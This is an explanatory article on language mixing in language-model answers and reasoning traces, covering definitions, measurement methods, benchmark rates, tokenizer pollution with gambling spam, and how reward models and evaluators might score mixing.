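# How reward models and evaluators should treat language mixing in model outputs

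## What language mixing is and who scores it

Language mixing is the presence of more than one language in a language model's output. It can be as small as a single character. Suppose a user asks in Korean how to take a medicine, and the model replies "이 药은 식후에 드세요" ("take this medicine after meals"), using the Chinese character 药 in place of the Korean word 약. Or suppose a user asks in English for the remainder when 2^10 is divided by 7. The model starts its working in English, writing that 2^3 leaves a remainder of 1, continues in Chinese for two lines (所以 2^9 除以 7 余 1。再乘以 2，余数是 2。 "So 2^9 divided by 7 leaves 1; multiply by 2 again and the remainder is 2"), and then answers in English that the remainder is 2.

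In the Korean case, the mixing is in the answer, the text meant for the user. In the math case, the answer is entirely in English, but the reasoning trace contains Chinese. The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working out an answer. Some products show users the trace, while others hide it or show a summary.

Both examples have real counterparts. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes fragments of simplified Chinese in a Korean model's answers, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made mixed-language traces widely known in 2025. People who train and grade models therefore have to decide which mixing to penalize and which to leave alone.

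### Code-switching and language confusion

Bilingual people mix languages constantly, and mostly on purpose. Linguists call this code-switching. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons for it, including that one language has a word the other lacks, or a less ambiguous one.

Language confusion is mistaken language mixing. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for a model's failure to write in the language the user wants, and distinguished it from natural code-switching. For example, a model may answer an Arabic question entirely in English, write some lines in Arabic and others in English, or insert a single English word into an Arabic sentence. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie,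 Schmid and Schütze, 2025) also defines confusion by the user's need. "Language mixing" is a neutral term that covers both useful and mistaken mixing.

A definition of language mixing based on what the user wants is hard to apply, because users rarely say which language they want. Sometimes a prompt ends with "Reply in Turkish", but more often the only clue is the prompt language, the language the user wrote the request in. The sensible default is to answer in that language.

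The default is unclear when the prompt itself mixes languages. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, study such prompts and separate two situations. In the first, a sentence in one language contains words from another, as in "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?" (the Korean words mean "warm-up set" and "exercise"). The grammar is English, which makes English the matrix language, and the user presumably expects a reply in English. Automatic counts tend to use a cruder definition of the matrix language, the language with the most tokens (words or pieces of words). In the second situation, the instruction is in one language and the material is in another. Someone who pastes in an English article and asks in Korean for an explanation wants the explanation in Korean, but someone who pastes in an English email and asks in Korean for a revision wants the revised email in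 English.

So the same characters can be an error or what the user asked for. Korean is a good example because a large part of its vocabulary came from Chinese. *HanjaBridge* (2025) points out that 연구 and 研究 are the same word, "research", in two scripts. Koreans today write almost everything in Hangul, the Korean alphabet, but they sometimes add Chinese characters to settle an ambiguity. For example, 약 can mean "medicine" or "approximately", and writing 약(藥) shows that it means "medicine". South Korea's *Framework Act on Korean Language* (2019) requires public institutions to write official documents in Hangul but lets them add Chinese characters in parentheses in prescribed cases. By contrast, the stray 药 in the opening example replaces the Korean word instead of explaining it. It is also the simplified form used in mainland China, which a Korean reader who learned the traditional 藥 may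 not recognize.

A program that looks only for Chinese characters cannot tell these two cases apart. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, print a Korean answer about patents that glosses its key terms in the ordinary way, for instance 개량 발명(改良發明), "improvement invention". Their automatic count of Korean tokens gives the answer a lower score, partly because of those glosses. Oh and colleagues left Chinese characters out of their count of intrusions from unrelated languages because the characters overlap with legitimate Korean spelling. This avoids penalizing the glosses, but it would also miss an intrusion such as 药.

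Suppressing a script altogether has a similar drawback. In *Smoothie-Qwen*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) altered a model to make Chinese characters unlikely, then asked it for the numbers one to three in Chinese. It gave the pronunciations (yī, èr and so on) without the characters. Ji and colleagues count this as fulfilling the request, but it probably wouldn't satisfy a student who wanted to learn to write the numerals.

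Plenty of other mixing is harmless or necessary. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the examples of product and programming names such as Python and iPhone, language lessons, and code, most of which uses English characters whatever the language of the request. They conclude that no rule confining a model to one language can work. *CSWBench* (2026), a benchmark for creative writing, goes further and treats a good switch as an achievement. It assesses each switch for "licensing", "contextual appropriateness" and "functional gain", or roughly whether the situation permits the switch, whether it fits there and whether it adds anything. To judge this, a grader needs the prompt as well as the response, and sometimes information about the user.

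If confusion means text in a language the user did not want, it is unclear how the term applies to reasoning traces, which the user may never read. The two Chinese lines in the math example might be a slip, or the model might have picked the handier phrase, as a bilingual person would. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) note that some earlier research treated switching in traces as an error, whereas they set out to find the kinds that help.

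Because reasoning traces are full of mathematics, evaluators need a convention for where a switch begins and ends. Li and colleagues skip formulas and code and mark a switch at the first word of ordinary text in the new language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) uses a classifier to label each step as in the target language, in another language or in no language, and excludes steps that contain only mathematics, such as "2^3 = 8", from the calculation.

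### How a model picks its next word

A model writes one token at a time. Common words are often single tokens and rarer ones break into several. Even a single Chinese character can be split across tokens, which is a nuisance for anyone trying to filter Chinese out. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score z, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

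p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens the probabilities when low and flattens them when high. The software then draws a token, usually one of the most likely few, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Marchisio and colleagues give a toy example in which "the quick brown" has five candidate next tokens: "fox" with a score of 0.75, "dog" with 0.20, "cube" with −0.10, 狐狸 (Chinese for "fox") with −0.20 and "after" with −0.30. At a temperature of 1, "fox" has a probability of 36.5% and 狐狸 has 14.1%. At 0.3, the probability of 狐狸 falls to 3.3%. A single unlucky draw can therefore produce a stray Chinese word without any plan to change languages. The next token depends on everything written so far, including the stray word, so the text may return to English or continue in Chinese.

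Developers can use constrained decoding, which blocks some tokens while the model writes, such as all those in Chinese script. This involves no training or scoring, and neither do some other remedies. Marchisio and colleagues propose lowering the temperature or putting a few example questions and answers in the prompt, and Ji and colleagues edited the output weights of a finished model without retraining it. Developers can also influence mixing through training, where the choice of what to score matters a great deal.

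### What each stage of training scores

In **pretraining**, the first stage, the model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next token. Its penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Lee and colleagues point out that this objective contains no explicit penalty for language mixing. In the opening example, the true next token is 약. Giving probability to 药, which has the right meaning in the wrong script, raises the loss exactly as much as giving the same probability to 책, "book". Where the training text mixes languages, the model learns to predict that too.

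**Supervised fine-tuning** applies much the same loss to a smaller set of example prompts with good responses, so that the model learns to answer requests rather than just continue text. The model learns to imitate whatever the examples do. Li and colleagues suggest that these examples are mostly in one language because people have to read them, and that the next stage reinforces the habit, though they did not measure this.

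**Preference tuning** trains a model toward responses that a person or an automated system preferred. The training data is usually pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. In a pair from Lee and colleagues, the prompt asks in Korean for travel tips, the chosen response gives them in Korean, and the rejected response gives the same tips in English. Some methods train the language model directly on such pairs. Others first use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score higher. This second approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback when the preferences come from people.

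An AI judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to score a response or compare two, often with written criteria. It can replace the human raters or the reward model. Developers also use AI judges to evaluate finished models.

None of these graders contains a rule about language unless someone adds one. If both responses in every preference pair are in flawless Korean, the pairs carry no information about mixing. If raters preferred a well-informed answer with a stray Chinese character (药) to a dull one without it, a reward model may learn that the character hardly matters.

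**Correctness-only reinforcement learning** trains the model on problems with checkable answers instead of on preferences. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and passes or fails the attempt. Papers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In the math example, the program would check for a 2 at the end and ignore everything before it. A developer who cares about the trace can add a language-consistency reward, which is an extra reward for writing in a chosen language.

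| Training stage | Does anything score the answer? | Does anything score the trace? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No; the loss applies to predictions of existing text | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No; the loss applies to predictions of example responses | No, though the examples may include traces to imitate |
| Preference tuning | Yes, by people, a reward model or an AI judge | Only if developers include it in what the grader reads |
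| Correctness-only reinforcement learning | Yes, as right or wrong | No |
| The same, with a language-consistency reward | Yes, as right or wrong | Yes, for its language |

The "no" for traces in correctness-only training means that nothing scores the trace, but training still changes it. When an attempt succeeds, the algorithm makes the whole attempt more likely, including the trace. If the trace with two Chinese lines reached the right remainder and an all-English attempt got it wrong, the update would favor the Chinese lines, even though nobody asked for Chinese. The opposite can happen just as easily, so an unscored trace can drift toward whatever goes along with right answers.

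Preference tuning can also affect the reasoning trace indirectly, even when the grader reads only the answers, because the same model writes both.

### What the evidence has to settle

Finding out whether current graders penalize mixing requires testing them on pairs of responses that differ only in their mixing, because the design of the training stages does not settle the question. A reward model could penalize every foreign character, including the gloss in 약(藥), or it could give no penalty to whole sentences in the wrong language as long as the content is good, and these faults need opposite corrections.

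Mixing languages may help a model reason. If it does, penalizing mixed traces will cause more wrong answers, but the penalty will do little harm if mixing is only a leftover from training. A correlation between mixing and success can't show whether mixing helps, because hard problems could cause both more mixing and more failures. Experiments that force a model to stay in one language or to switch are more informative, although blocking tokens can also disrupt the writing for reasons unrelated to language.

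How much language mixing harms a reader depends on who the reader is. The reader of an answer is the user, who may barely mind one stray character or may be left unable to tell which medicine to take. The reader of a trace may be a developer looking for a bug, or it may be a monitor, which is a person or program that checks the model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Legibility and monitorability both matter to these readers. Legibility is how readily a person or program can understand a trace, so two lines of plain Chinese are legible to a monitor that can read Chinese. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from what it can read, usually the trace. A trace can be legible without being monitorable, because even one in flawless English can omit information the monitor needs.

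An answer is written for its reader, while a reasoning trace mainly serves to help the model get the answer right. Scoring the trace can change how the model reasons as well as how the reasoning looks. Still, a single rule for answers and traces would be simpler, and users do read traces in products that display them. The case for one strict rule would be strong if mixing in traces doesn't help the model and seriously hinders monitors. But if mixing helps the model and monitors can still read the traces, penalizing it would make the traces tidier at the expense of accuracy.

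## How often models mix languages, in answers and in reasoning

In 2025, the leading commercial models seldom put stray foreign text in their answers. In a test by the Qwen team at Alibaba, most of them put stray Chinese or Japanese characters in fewer than 1 in 100 translations. Reasoning traces mixed languages more than answers did, but the amount varied with the model, the prompt language and the difficulty of the problem. It also varied with the measure researchers used, since the usual measures can give the same text very different scores.

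### Counting answers that contain an error

Marchisio and colleagues designed the Language Confusion Benchmark to count answers with any language error. Their software splits each answer into lines, and a program called fastText guesses the language of every line of more than four words. The line-level pass rate is the percentage of answers in which all those lines are in the language the user wanted.

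The software then checks the remaining answers for single stray words. In languages with a non-Latin script, such as Korean, it looks for English dictionary words. In languages with a Latin script, such as Turkish, it looks for characters from any other script. The word-level pass rate is the percentage of these remaining answers with no stray word.

The word-level rate leaves out answers that have already failed the line-level check, so a model that usually answers in the wrong language can still score very well on it. Suppose a model gets 100 Arabic prompts and answers 99 in English and one in flawless Arabic. Its line-level rate L is 1%, but its word-level rate W is 100%, because the only answer counted is clean. The benchmark therefore combines the two rates using their harmonic mean, 2LW / (L + W), which stays close to the lower rate. Here it is about 2%, whereas the ordinary average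 would be 50.5%.

The Korean sentence about medicine, with its stray Chinese character 药, would pass both checks. It has only four words, too few for fastText, and the word-level check for Korean looks only for English.

### Measuring how much of a text is mixed

Pass rates suit answers, where a reader may want no errors at all. Traces can run to thousands of words, and researchers usually measure the proportions of each language instead. One common measure is the Code-Mixing Index, which Lin and Jurgens define as

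index = (Σ w_i − max w_i) / (n − u)

where w_i is the number of words in language i, n is the total number of words and u is the number that belong to no particular language, such as numerals. In other words, the index is the share of words outside the dominant language. If a trace is 50% English, 30% Chinese and 20% French, its index is 0.5.

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, use the entropy of the language distribution, which is higher when a text is spread more evenly over more languages:

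H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of language i. For the same trace, H = 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609, or about 1.03 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). A trace that is half English and half Chinese also has an index of 0.5, but its entropy is only 0.69. A trace in one language scores zero on both measures.

Neither measure accounts for the order of the languages. A 100-word trace with 50 English words, then 30 Chinese and then 20 French gets the same scores as one with the same word counts that changes language at every word, although the second would be much harder to read. Lin and Jurgens therefore also calculate how often neighboring words differ in language, which happens at 2 of the 99 word boundaries in the first trace and at all 99 in the second.

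Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, add the number of switch points to the numerator of the index. Their version gives the tidy trace a score of 0.52 and the other 1.49. They keep the name Code-Mixing Index, so a reader has to check the formula before comparing values from different papers.

A more serious problem is that a low score on these measures can mean that the model stayed in the user's language or that it abandoned that language completely. A trace entirely in English scores zero on all of them, even if the user wrote in Hindi. Pooling traces can also raise the score when no single trace mixes languages. As Wang and colleagues describe their calculation, they average the language shares over a whole set of traces before taking the entropy, so ten traces entirely in English and ten entirely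 in French would score 0.69.

### Where language identification fails

All of these numbers depend on language-identification software, which is least reliable on short or mixed-language text. Wang and colleagues label a line "unknown" when fastText's confidence is below 0.5, and they note that such lines usually mix several languages or consist mostly of symbols. Standard tools also don't label individual words. Marchisio and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models labeled words with F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms, between 79 and 86 out of 100. They judged this too low, so they used a dictionary instead.

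Lin and Jurgens label every word, mainly with a tool called Lingua. Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese don't put spaces between words, so they first use other software to separate them. In a check on 140 traces, their method labeled 93.3% of words correctly. At that rate, if the errors fell at random, a 1,000-word trace in a single language would appear to contain about 67 foreign words. To limit such errors, they ask a language model which languages the whole trace contains before labeling the words, and that step was right 94.2% of the time.

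Closely related languages are another likely source of error. On the Language Confusion Benchmark, eight models passed more than 98% of prompts overall at line level, and all eight had their lowest score in Indonesian. Indonesian and Malay are very similar, so fastText may have labeled some Indonesian text as Malay, though the models may also have been worse at Indonesian.

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team chose to count characters by script, which avoids most of this guesswork. This method would catch the 药 in the Korean sentence, but it can't distinguish Spanish from English, or a stray character from a legitimate gloss.

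Even a perfect detector would show only which languages are present, not why the model switched. A stray word may have been sampled by chance or may come from the training text, like the strings from Chinese gambling adverts that have turned up in ChatGPT. A count alone also doesn't show whether switching helped the model. To relate mixing to accuracy, Lin and Jurgens also needed a record of right and wrong answers. A pass rate doesn't measure whether the user noticed the mixing or minded it.

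### Rates in answers

The Language Confusion Benchmark (2024) covers 15 languages. It has 2,600 prompts for which the user expects a reply in the prompt's language, and 4,500 English prompts that ask for a reply in another language. OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 98.9% of the same-language prompts at line level, while Meta's Llama 3 70B passed only 46.0%. Llama 3 passed 95.5% of the Portuguese prompts but only 8% of the Chinese ones and none of the Korean ones, mostly because it answered in English.

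The model failed even though it could write those languages. On six of them, including Korean and Chinese, the base version of Llama 3 70B (before Meta trained it to follow instructions) passed on 94.7% of prompts, while the finished version passed on 12.1%. The next release, Llama 3.1 70B, passed on 99.0% across all 15 languages. So by the end of the study, the better models rarely replied entirely in the wrong language, which is the worst kind of confusion.

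Requests for a different language were harder. GPT-4o passed 92.4% of the English prompts that asked for another language, Llama 3.1 70B passed 81.4% and Llama 3 70B passed 30.3%. A version of Command R+ did best, at 95.4%, though its developer, Cohere, also employed Marchisio and colleagues. On a subset of deliberately complex prompts, GPT-4o's rate fell to 82.1%. Longer prompts didn't consistently cause more errors, so Marchisio and colleagues attribute the errors to complexity rather than length.

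These rates hold only for the conditions of the test. Marchisio and colleagues cut answers off at 100 tokens, so they could not detect slips later in a long reply. They also left out prompts that called for code, equations or lists, because language identification works badly on them. They sampled at a low temperature of 0.3. When they raised it to 1 for Cohere's Command R, the average word-level pass rate in six languages dropped from 96.3% to 86.5%.

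In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues decided against using the benchmark for their own measurements because they found that some of its prompts require code-switching and that its detector sometimes names the wrong language. Instead, they had models translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They kept only sentences whose reference translations contained no Latin letters, so that any Latin letter in the output would count as an error. They counted the responses with at least one stray character.

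| Model | Responses with stray Chinese or Japanese characters | Responses with stray Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.04% | 1.06% |
| Grok 4 | 0.18% | 1.21% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 0.99% | 1.74% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 2.27% | 5.07% |

GPT-5-Chat's 0.57% is about one translation in 175. Any one user would rarely see this, but a company that serves millions of answers a day would still produce thousands with mixed languages. The Qwen team's own model did worst, which suggests that the team didn't choose the test to flatter it. Larger and newer models did not reliably mix languages less. GPT-5-Chat inserted Chinese or Japanese characters more often than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so more often than a version of DeepSeek-V3 from earlier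 that year (0.14%).

The rate of language mixing in translation may not predict the rate in other uses. Zhang and colleagues also gave some open models exam-style questions in Arabic, Hebrew, Greek, Russian and Vietnamese. The rate of stray Chinese or Japanese characters rose from 1.0% in translation to 2.21% on the questions for Qwen3-30B, but fell from 3.0% to 0.87% for Llama 3.1 8B. All the commercial models in the table now have successors, so the figures describe 2025 rather than the present.

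### Rates in reasoning traces

Language mixing in reasoning traces first attracted wide attention through o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. In January 2025, users began posting examples of o1's displayed reasoning switching to Chinese. One of them, Rishab Jain, pointed out that nothing in the conversation had been in Chinese, according to Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT’s Algorithm ‘Think’ in Chinese?* In a January 9 post quoted by TechSpot, Ted Xiao said the latest models often switch to Chinese in the middle of hard reasoning.

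OpenAI did not immediately give Gizmodo an explanation. Outsiders had offered several theories by January 14, when Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes* (2025) carried a TechCrunch report. Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI cautioned that nobody outside OpenAI could verify observations of such an opaque system. The posts show that the model switched languages, but not how often, since people rarely post screenshots of traces that stay in English.

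Wang and colleagues could measure language mixing more systematically, partly because many reasoning models can be downloaded. They tested 12 models, including DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen models and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Some of the problems were logic puzzles in six languages about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from what the characters say, and the puzzles get harder as the number of characters rises from two to eight. The other problems were multiple-choice exam questions in 15 languages and 18 subjects.

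Traces mixed languages most when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. For a Llama 70B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by training it on R1's outputs, entropy on the puzzles was 0.01 for English prompts, 0.12 for Chinese, 0.43 for French and 0.51 for Arabic. The French figure is surprising because French is not rare in training data.

The pattern holds on average, but some individual results don't fit it. For the full R1, the entropy was 0.48 in French but 0.06 in Arabic and 0.01 in Japanese, both below the 0.08 for Chinese. Entropy is equally low for a trace entirely in Japanese and one entirely in English, so the Japanese figure alone doesn't show that R1 reasoned in Japanese.

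Distilled models also mixed languages more on average than the models they started from. The Llama 70B model's average entropy on the puzzles rose from 0.07 to 0.23 after distillation, and two Qwen models showed smaller increases. The final answers mostly stayed in the prompt language, so a user who read only those would have seen little sign of the mixing in the traces.

Mixing also generally increased with difficulty. It tended to rise with the number of islanders in the puzzles, and all ten models that Wang and colleagues list mixed languages more on college mathematics than on elementary mathematics. For the distilled Llama 70B model, the entropy was 0.11 in elementary mathematics, 0.32 in high school and 0.39 in college. Models also mixed languages more in science and mathematics than in the humanities and social sciences. Wang and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains this gap,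 because the models were about equally accurate in both groups of subjects.

The results for science and mathematics may overstate language mixing. Traces in those subjects contain many lines of symbols, which fastText tends to mislabel, and each wrong label makes a trace look more mixed. College mathematics presumably produces more of these lines than elementary arithmetic. The puzzles are better evidence that difficulty matters, because they consist mainly of ordinary sentences and differ only in size.

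Lin and Jurgens's Code-Switched Reasoning corpus (CORE) has a wider scope, with about 14,000 traces from 17 models and prompts in 23 languages and 12 scripts. The prompts come from 10 datasets and cover moral and cultural questions as well as mathematics and logic. Lin and Jurgens used half of the traces to develop a classification of switching and the other half to measure switching. They excluded English prompts from the second half because these seldom lead to switching, as Wang and colleagues also found.

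For most prompt languages, the models reasoned mainly in English. For Arabic, Hindi and Thai, they often reasoned mainly in Chinese, with some of the prompt language mixed in. Lin and Jurgens had expected models to mix related or neighboring languages, as people do, but Arabic, Hindi and Thai are unrelated to one another and use different scripts.

The choice of models may explain part of this result. Nine of the 17, including all the DeepSeek ones, officially support only English and Chinese, so the result might not hold for models with good Arabic. Even DeepSeek models don't always show it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the distilled Llama 70B model used more Latin script, not Chinese, as Hindi puzzles got harder.

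Some of the mixing in CORE is also orderly. Models often quoted a phrase from the prompt in its original language and then reasoned about it in another, or translated the prompt before reasoning about it. An English trace that quotes an Arabic question is mixed by any of the measures above, but the model hasn't drifted between languages as o1 appeared to in the screenshots.

Winata and colleagues reached a seemingly contrary conclusion. They had GPT-5.2 rewrite short factual questions as mixtures of English and another language, in 16 variants that included Hindi, Korean and Toba Batak, a language of Indonesia. They describe the tested models' reasoning traces as "consistently in English", even when most of the question was in the other language.

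The prompts are a more likely explanation for the disagreement than the models. Differences between models can't fully explain it, because Winata and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues had found mixing in Qwen3 models of the same sizes. Every question from Winata and colleagues already contained some English, which may have led the models to use English from the start. Recalling a fact also takes less reasoning than solving a college mathematics problem, and Wang and colleagues found less mixing on easier problems. Each prompt in CORE was in a single language, and many required long reasoning.

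## Why models mix: vocabulary, training text and internal representations

Some causes of language mixing are in place before a model has learned anything. Its vocabulary lets certain words be written with fewer tokens in one language than in another. Its training text is mostly in a few languages, and its last layer can favor those languages when it ranks possible next words. Researchers have tested a few of these causes by altering a model and checking whether mixing fell. They inferred the others from patterns in vocabularies and outputs, which is weaker evidence.

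### Building a vocabulary from text

Before training a model, developers fix its vocabulary, the list of tokens it can read and write. Many use a method called byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes as tokens. An English letter takes one byte, and a Chinese character usually takes three. A program counts every pair of neighboring tokens in a large body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and then counts again. If "t" and "h" are the most common pair, "th" becomes a token, and "th" and "e" may later merge into "the". The program stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, so rarer words stay in pieces. For example, OpenAI's tokenizer splits "indivisible" into "indiv" and "isible" (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*).

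Because the tokenizer chooses merges by frequency, the languages that dominate its training text get most of the tokens. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team sorted Qwen3's 151,936 tokens by script and counted 94,666 in Latin script, 27,658 in Chinese or Japanese characters, and 19,257 in all other scripts together. The rest are symbols. Korean, Arabic, Thai, Russian and many other languages share about an eighth of the vocabulary, so their words are more likely to need several tokens.

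The same idea can also take fewer tokens in one major language than in another. Li and colleagues found a model writing in Chinese that division by zero "会 undefined" ("will be undefined"). The English word is one token, whereas the Chinese equivalents, 无意义 and 未定义, are two each. The English word is also more exact, because 无意义 can mean "meaningless" in the everyday sense and 未定义 can suggest "not yet defined".

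Saving a token can't be the whole explanation, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities doesn't include how many more tokens a word will need. Length might matter indirectly, for example if training favored traces that reached an answer within a token limit. But "undefined" is both shorter and clearer, so we can't tell from this example whether length or clarity mattered, or whether the model had simply read "undefined" more often in mathematical text.

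### Spam phrases that became tokens

Byte-pair encoding will turn any phrase that is repeated often enough in the text into a token, including an advert. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a Chinese news site in mC4, a public collection of web text, that had ordinary articles with spam at the start and end of its pages. The name of one lottery game appeared 67 times, so a program that counts pairs would treat it like a very common word.

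They then examined the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in 2024 and was still using for GPT-5 in August 2025. A panel of experts judged 773 of its Chinese tokens longer than two characters, or 46.6%, to be "polluted", meaning undesirable, uncommon or useless. Of these, 459 came from online gambling and 219 from adult content. One polluted token is 天天中彩票, roughly "win the lottery every day". The polluted share was 1.00% in Qwen's vocabulary, 0.17% in DeepSeek's and zero in the older vocabulary that OpenAI used for GPT-4.

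The share for GPT-4o is less certain than these figures suggest. In the August 2025 version of the paper, gambling and adult content together make up about 41% of the long Chinese tokens, but *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT* (Pinheiro, 2026) cites a figure of just over 23% from the version published that November.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried to infer the contents of the training text from the vocabulary. Tokens that the program merges earlier have lower numbers and tend to be more frequent, so a token's number roughly indicates how common it was. They measured this relation on public collections of text, applied it to GPT-4o, and estimated that pages related to one adult film actress made up about 0.5% of its Chinese pretraining text. This is speculation, as the paper's title indicates, because OpenAI has not published the data, and a developer can build a vocabulary from one body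 of text and train the model on another.

OpenAI's models handle these tokens badly. GPT-4o correctly repeated 96.0% of normal long Chinese tokens but only 54.2% of the polluted ones, and explained 88.0% of the normal tokens but only 43.7% of the polluted ones. GPT-4-turbo, whose vocabulary splits the same phrases into ordinary pieces, repeated all of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the newer models' pretraining data contained long runs of adverts, which were rare in later training. That would also explain their observation that a model given one polluted token tends to produce others.

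### The advert strings of 2026

In January 2026, Chinese gambling slogans began to appear in the output of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Ryan_Rosztoczy1 posted an early report, which Pinheiro dates to January 27, in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The slogans had appeared in messages and in a code file. The pasted output showed repeated failed attempts to use the file-editing tool, with lottery slogans and scraps of Thai, Telugu and Hindi between them.

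In February, a second forum post, *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, described the same problem in the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 was supposed to call a tool but instead wrote adverts for gambling sites in Chinese and some Thai. The instructions contained no Chinese, and the model had not searched the web. The developer later removed two settings that control tool calls and could not reproduce the problem. A Japanese user of GPT-5.3-Codex posted a log from February 20 in which a normal message in Japanese ended with a lottery slogan. According to this user, the Chinese appeared only when the model was working with a very long text, and it did not appear when Codex 5.2 did the same task.

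GPT-5.4 had the problem too. In *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, a developer whose product was already in use reported that slogans appeared in place of updates to insurance records. *Agent says transitions calls aloud and speaks Chinese instead of transitioning*, a post on the forum of the telephone-agent company Retell AI, describes agents reading such strings aloud during calls. In *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*, another user found gambling words after the reports from scheduled Codex tasks.

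OpenAI's support staff had asked for logs early in the year. On July 24, they acknowledged the problem and said they expected a future model update to fix it. *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026) ("Why does ChatGPT keep putting porn and gambling adverts in titles?"), an article by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr), gives the date as July 25.

By mid-August, ordinary users were seeing the adverts in the titles ChatGPT gives to conversations. One title about Sisyphus and happiness ended with 娱乐主管, "entertainment manager". By September, ifanr found fewer adverts in titles and almost none in answers or reasoning. But on October 16, Pinheiro was discussing creativity with ChatGPT in Portuguese when a notification showed 彩在线, which resembles the wording of online lottery services.

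All the available explanations come from outsiders. Some users suspected hacking or covert advertising, but their only evidence was the strings themselves. Others blamed failed tool calls. Retell AI concluded that the slogans appeared alongside tool-call instructions that GPT-5.4 should have kept out of its visible text.

Ifanr inferred that a separate, smaller reasoning model writes the titles and sometimes fails to stop. In one case the title ran on into what looked like the model's notes about title length. The model has to keep producing text after the title's natural end, and Ifanr suggests that it then draws from a pool of tokens it can't interpret, many of which are adverts. In this account, OpenAI removed the adverts from the training text but not from the vocabulary, so the model had almost no training on them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues assume instead that pretraining included plenty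 of them. Their version fits somewhat better with the tendency of one polluted token to bring out others, since a model could hardly have learned such associations without training on text that contained them.

In many of these cases, the slogans appeared where the model should have ended its text or called a tool, so it is plausible that something else failed first and the vocabulary only determined which irrelevant text came out. But as Pinheiro notes, nobody has shown that the polluted tokens caused these outputs. A controlled test would be to train the same model with a clean vocabulary, which only OpenAI can do.

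Comparisons with other companies don't settle it either. Ifanr says that models with clean vocabularies never have this problem, but OpenAI's models aren't the only ones that produce stray script in general. In May, *AI Studio Real-time Actions contain Asian language characters* (LukeConnell, 2026) reported such characters at the end of English text in a Google product, though LukeConnell doesn't call them adverts. Ifanr also traces the first reports to GPT-5.3, but the first post named no model and came before OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), which is dated February 5.

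An earlier incident shows why it is risky to guess causes from strange output. In February 2024, ChatGPT wrote nonsense for some users, though neither its vocabulary nor its training text was at fault. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced the problem to faulty calculations on certain configurations of graphics chips, which made the software choose slightly wrong token numbers.

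Whatever caused the slogans, they are the easiest kind of mixing to grade. No user asked for them and they add nothing to the answer, so a grader can penalize them without discouraging anything useful.

### How the last layer ranks candidates

A stray word that fits the meaning, such as 药 in the Korean sentence about medicine, probably has a different cause. By the time a model picks a token, it has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. Each token i in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, its output embedding e_i. The model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives the token's raw score, or logit. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team split this product into three factors:

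logit_i = h · e_i = ‖h‖ × ‖e_i‖ × cos(h, e_i)

If we picture each list as an arrow, ‖h‖ and ‖e_i‖ are the lengths of the arrows, or norms. The cosine measures how closely the arrows point the same way, and it can be read as how well the token fits the context. The length of h is the same for every candidate, so it can't change their order. The length of e_i varies by token but not by context, so a token with a long embedding can score higher than one that fits better.

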